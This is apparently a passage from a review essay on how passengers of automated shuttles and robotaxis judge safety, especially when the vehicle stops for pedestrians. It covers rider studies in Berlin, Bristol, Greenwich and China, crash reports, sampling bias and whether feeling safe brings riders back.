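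Even a correct figure would not show what happens at a crossing, because the fenced airfield had no pedestrians. The effect of facing backwards could be larger when the vehicle brakes for someone the passenger can't see. But braking pushes a backward-facing passenger into the seat instead of against a seat belt, which may feel less abrupt.

Participants' average rating of how much they trusted automated vehicles to respond to events rose from 6.8 before the rides to 7.8 after them, but the absence of pedestrians makes this result less encouraging too. The rating rose by 1.7 points among people who drove every day, from 6.6 to 8.3, and by only 0.4 among the others. The daily drivers began with less trust and ended with more, so low scores drifting back towards the average cannot fully explain the difference.

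But the vehicle had hardly any events to respond to on the runway. Participants had learned that it could follow a programmed circuit smoothly, and they seem to have concluded that it could also cope with the unexpected. That may be true, but the ride gave them no evidence for it.

### Robotaxi riders in China

Robotaxis are faster than these shuttles and usually have no staff on board. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China in October and November 2025 and took 22 trips themselves in three cities. Most of the interviewees had used Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Twelve of the 18 had taken five rides or fewer, and one had taken more than 100.

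Their views on safety were sharply divided. Some were anxious about having no control and doubted whether the designers had enough experience driving on real roads. Others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because they drove cautiously and obeyed the law. Some also felt safer without a driver because they couldn't get into a conflict with one.

The same caution also annoyed interviewees, who counted overly conservative driving among the service's main limitations. A car that slows for everyone near the kerb might therefore please one passenger and irritate another, and an average rating would hide both reactions.

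Waymo's screen can explain a long wait at a crossing, but the interviewees in China said they were not told enough about the car's operation and timing. They wanted feedback that explained its behaviour, and clearer help in an emergency. Some were unsure what to do if something went wrong.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help at such moments. Deng and He cite research by Gu and colleagues in which detailed text helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. They also cite work by Liu and colleagues suggesting that at night passengers are reassured more by having some control over the ride and by the company's reputation, while comfort matters more during the day. A stop for a pedestrian could plausibly worry passengers more at night too, since they may not see the person until late.

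Some interviewees were uncomfortable about leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine. In a study by Jia and colleagues, also cited by Deng and He, people preferred a robotaxi that would protect its passengers over pedestrians if it could not save both. The Berlin passengers worried more about people outside, but they were in little danger themselves. People can be more concerned about a pedestrian during an ordinary stop and still want the car to protect its passengers first in a disaster.

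These interviews with 18 people show the range of opinions better than how common each one is. Social media offer far more comments, but few describe how a ride felt. *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation* (2024) analysed posts about Apollo Go on the Chinese platform Weibo. Negative posts were mainly about lost jobs and safety, and also about news such as robotaxi breakdowns. Someone who posts angrily about unemployment may never have ridden in a robotaxi, or may feel safe in one.

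### Pedestrians who hesitate or get in the way

How pedestrians treat driverless cars also affects what riders experience at a crossing. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in US cities where these cars operate, mostly about meeting them as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Nineteen said they were more cautious around driverless cars, and 17 said they waited for the car to pass. One had stopped partway across a dark street because a car with nobody at the wheel was approaching.

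When a car yields to a pedestrian who doesn't trust it enough to cross, the stop achieves nothing and can look like a failure to the passenger. Twenty interviewees were unsure whether the cars had noticed them. A passenger may be able to see on a screen that the car has detected the pedestrian, but the pedestrian has no way of knowing.

Ten interviewees mentioned other people taking advantage of the cars, such as by cutting them off, crossing recklessly or deliberately stepping in front of them. Fourteen mentioned some kind of resistance, but this category ranges from criticising the cars on social media to attacking them. The count doesn't show how many interviewees had seen an attack, or whether anyone was inside the car at the time.

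Passengers in Berlin had already foreseen this problem. One expected groups of children to stand in front of the shuttle and refuse to move. "A bus driver could yell at the kids," they said, but an automated shuttle could not. Another had seen people walk in front of the shuttle because they knew it would stop, and admitted being willing to do the same to test it. In Greenwich, pedestrians mostly moved aside for an oncoming pod, but they stayed where they were in nine of the 33 cases where a pod came up from behind.

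Riders find it a nuisance when curious children block the car, but frightening when a hostile person does. The car will not drive at a person, which normally makes it trustworthy but in this situation leaves the rider stuck. A human driver could reverse, steer around the person or decide to leave. A Waymo rider can call support, but the "Pull over" button doesn't help because the car has already stopped.

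Trust questionnaires don't distinguish well between how safe riders feel from a crash and how safe they feel from other people. A rider who is certain that the car will stop for a pedestrian should give it a high trust score, but that certainty also makes a hostile pedestrian threatening, because the pedestrian can block the car. Researchers could ask about the two kinds of safety separately.

### Crash reports and injury rates

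News stories and crash reports rarely record how a rider felt. Nobody was riding in the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica. In the San Francisco case, where a father and Waymo disagreed about how close the car came to hitting a toddler, the father said the passenger reported the incident. That suggests concern, but the passenger may have been worried about the car's behaviour, the child or both.

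Injury rates don't measure how safe riders feel either, because injuries are much rarer than frightening stops. Suppose a service has an injury on one trip in 100,000 and a hard stop for a pedestrian on one trip in 100. Someone who rides twice a week for a year will probably experience about one hard stop and has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on a trip with an injury, so their opinion of the service will depend on the hard stop.

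Passengers' sense of safety and actual safety can move in opposite directions. Cars that brake hard whenever someone might step out may prevent injuries but frighten more passengers. Braking more gently, but no earlier, may make passengers feel safer while putting pedestrians in more danger. Hulse and colleagues argue that the public will accept automated vehicles only if they are safe and are also seen as safe.

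A small trial without accidents isn't strong evidence of actual safety either. The observers in Greenwich saw no collisions in 66 crossings, but they would have had about a 7% chance of seeing none even if the risk of a collision were one in 25 at each crossing. That risk would be unacceptable, so 66 crossings are far too few to show that the pods were safe enough.

### Who answers the questions

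Every group of riders in these studies probably liked automated vehicles more than the general public does. The Berlin team recruited people from earlier car-sharing and electric-vehicle projects and from an online group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle. About three quarters of them had a university degree. The Bristol team recruited some people who had already taken part in research on automated vehicles. The Greenwich team emailed 114 passengers from the first week, and at most half of them can have answered. Deng and He found robotaxi users in China through social media and personal contacts, and all of them were under 30.

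People who have had a bad experience are also less likely to be in a sample of current riders. Suppose 100 people try a robotaxi, and 80 rate their trust at 9 out of 10 and 20 rate it at 3. The average is 7.8. If the 20 with low trust never ride again, the average among regular riders will be 9, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Trust may therefore appear to grow with experience because people with low trust stopped riding.

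Surveys taken before and after a ride avoid this problem if the same people answer both, as they did in Bristol. But that study, like the Alcalá trial, had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from spending an hour and a half with friendly researchers. Innovation Salzburg reports that perceived safety increases with experience of a driverless shuttle. This is plausible, but may apply mainly to people willing to board one.

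### Does feeling safe bring riders back?

People who feel safer are more likely to say they would use an automated vehicle, but feeling safe doesn't seem to be the main reason they do. The robotaxi users interviewed by Deng and He had mostly tried the service because it was cheap, someone they knew recommended it or they were curious. Deng and He also cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which trust, usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment were all significantly correlated with the intention to use robotaxis. In a study by Wei and colleagues, which they also cite, intention depended on how well people expected the service to perform, how enjoyable it was and whether it was good value.

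Shuttle passengers gave similar answers. In one analysis in Nordhoff's thesis, the best predictor of whether people intended to use an automated shuttle was how much they enjoyed it. In another, which also included trust, it was how well the shuttle fitted their existing travel habits. The hidden-steward study treated a link between perceived safety and acceptance as a hypothesis for future research, even though its passengers felt very safe.

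Intentions are also weaker evidence than actual journeys. Linke-Wittich, Schäper and colleagues studied automated shuttle buses in public service in Berlin's Tegel district from early 2020 to mid-2022 (*Akzeptanzuntersuchung von hochautomatisierten Shuttlebussen im Realbetrieb in Berlin-Tegel*). They found no fundamental problem with acceptance, but regular demand never developed. The pandemic may have kept some people away, but the result still shows that people can accept a shuttle without wanting to use it.

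Slow speed may be part of the explanation. Passengers on the Berlin campus said that low speed made them feel safe, but one also wanted to arrive quickly. In an earlier questionnaire in Nordhoff's thesis, people liked the idea of automated shuttles but were less positive about their speed and how they compared with existing transport. An operator could make every encounter with a pedestrian feel safe by driving at walking pace, but passengers might then take the bus instead.

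Perceived safety may therefore be more of a minimum requirement than a selling point. People refuse to ride if a vehicle doesn't feel safe enough, but once it does, price and journey time matter more, and making a stop feel even safer may bring in few extra passengers. These studies can't show how safe a vehicle must feel before people will ride, and none of them measured how much more riders would pay for a car that felt safer around pedestrians.

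Robotaxi companies could learn more from their own records, which show when each car braked hard for a pedestrian, who was on board and whether that person booked again. Comparing those riders with others who made similar trips without a hard stop would show whether one frightening moment makes people less likely to ride again. The comparison would also include people who quit riding, whom surveys of current users miss.
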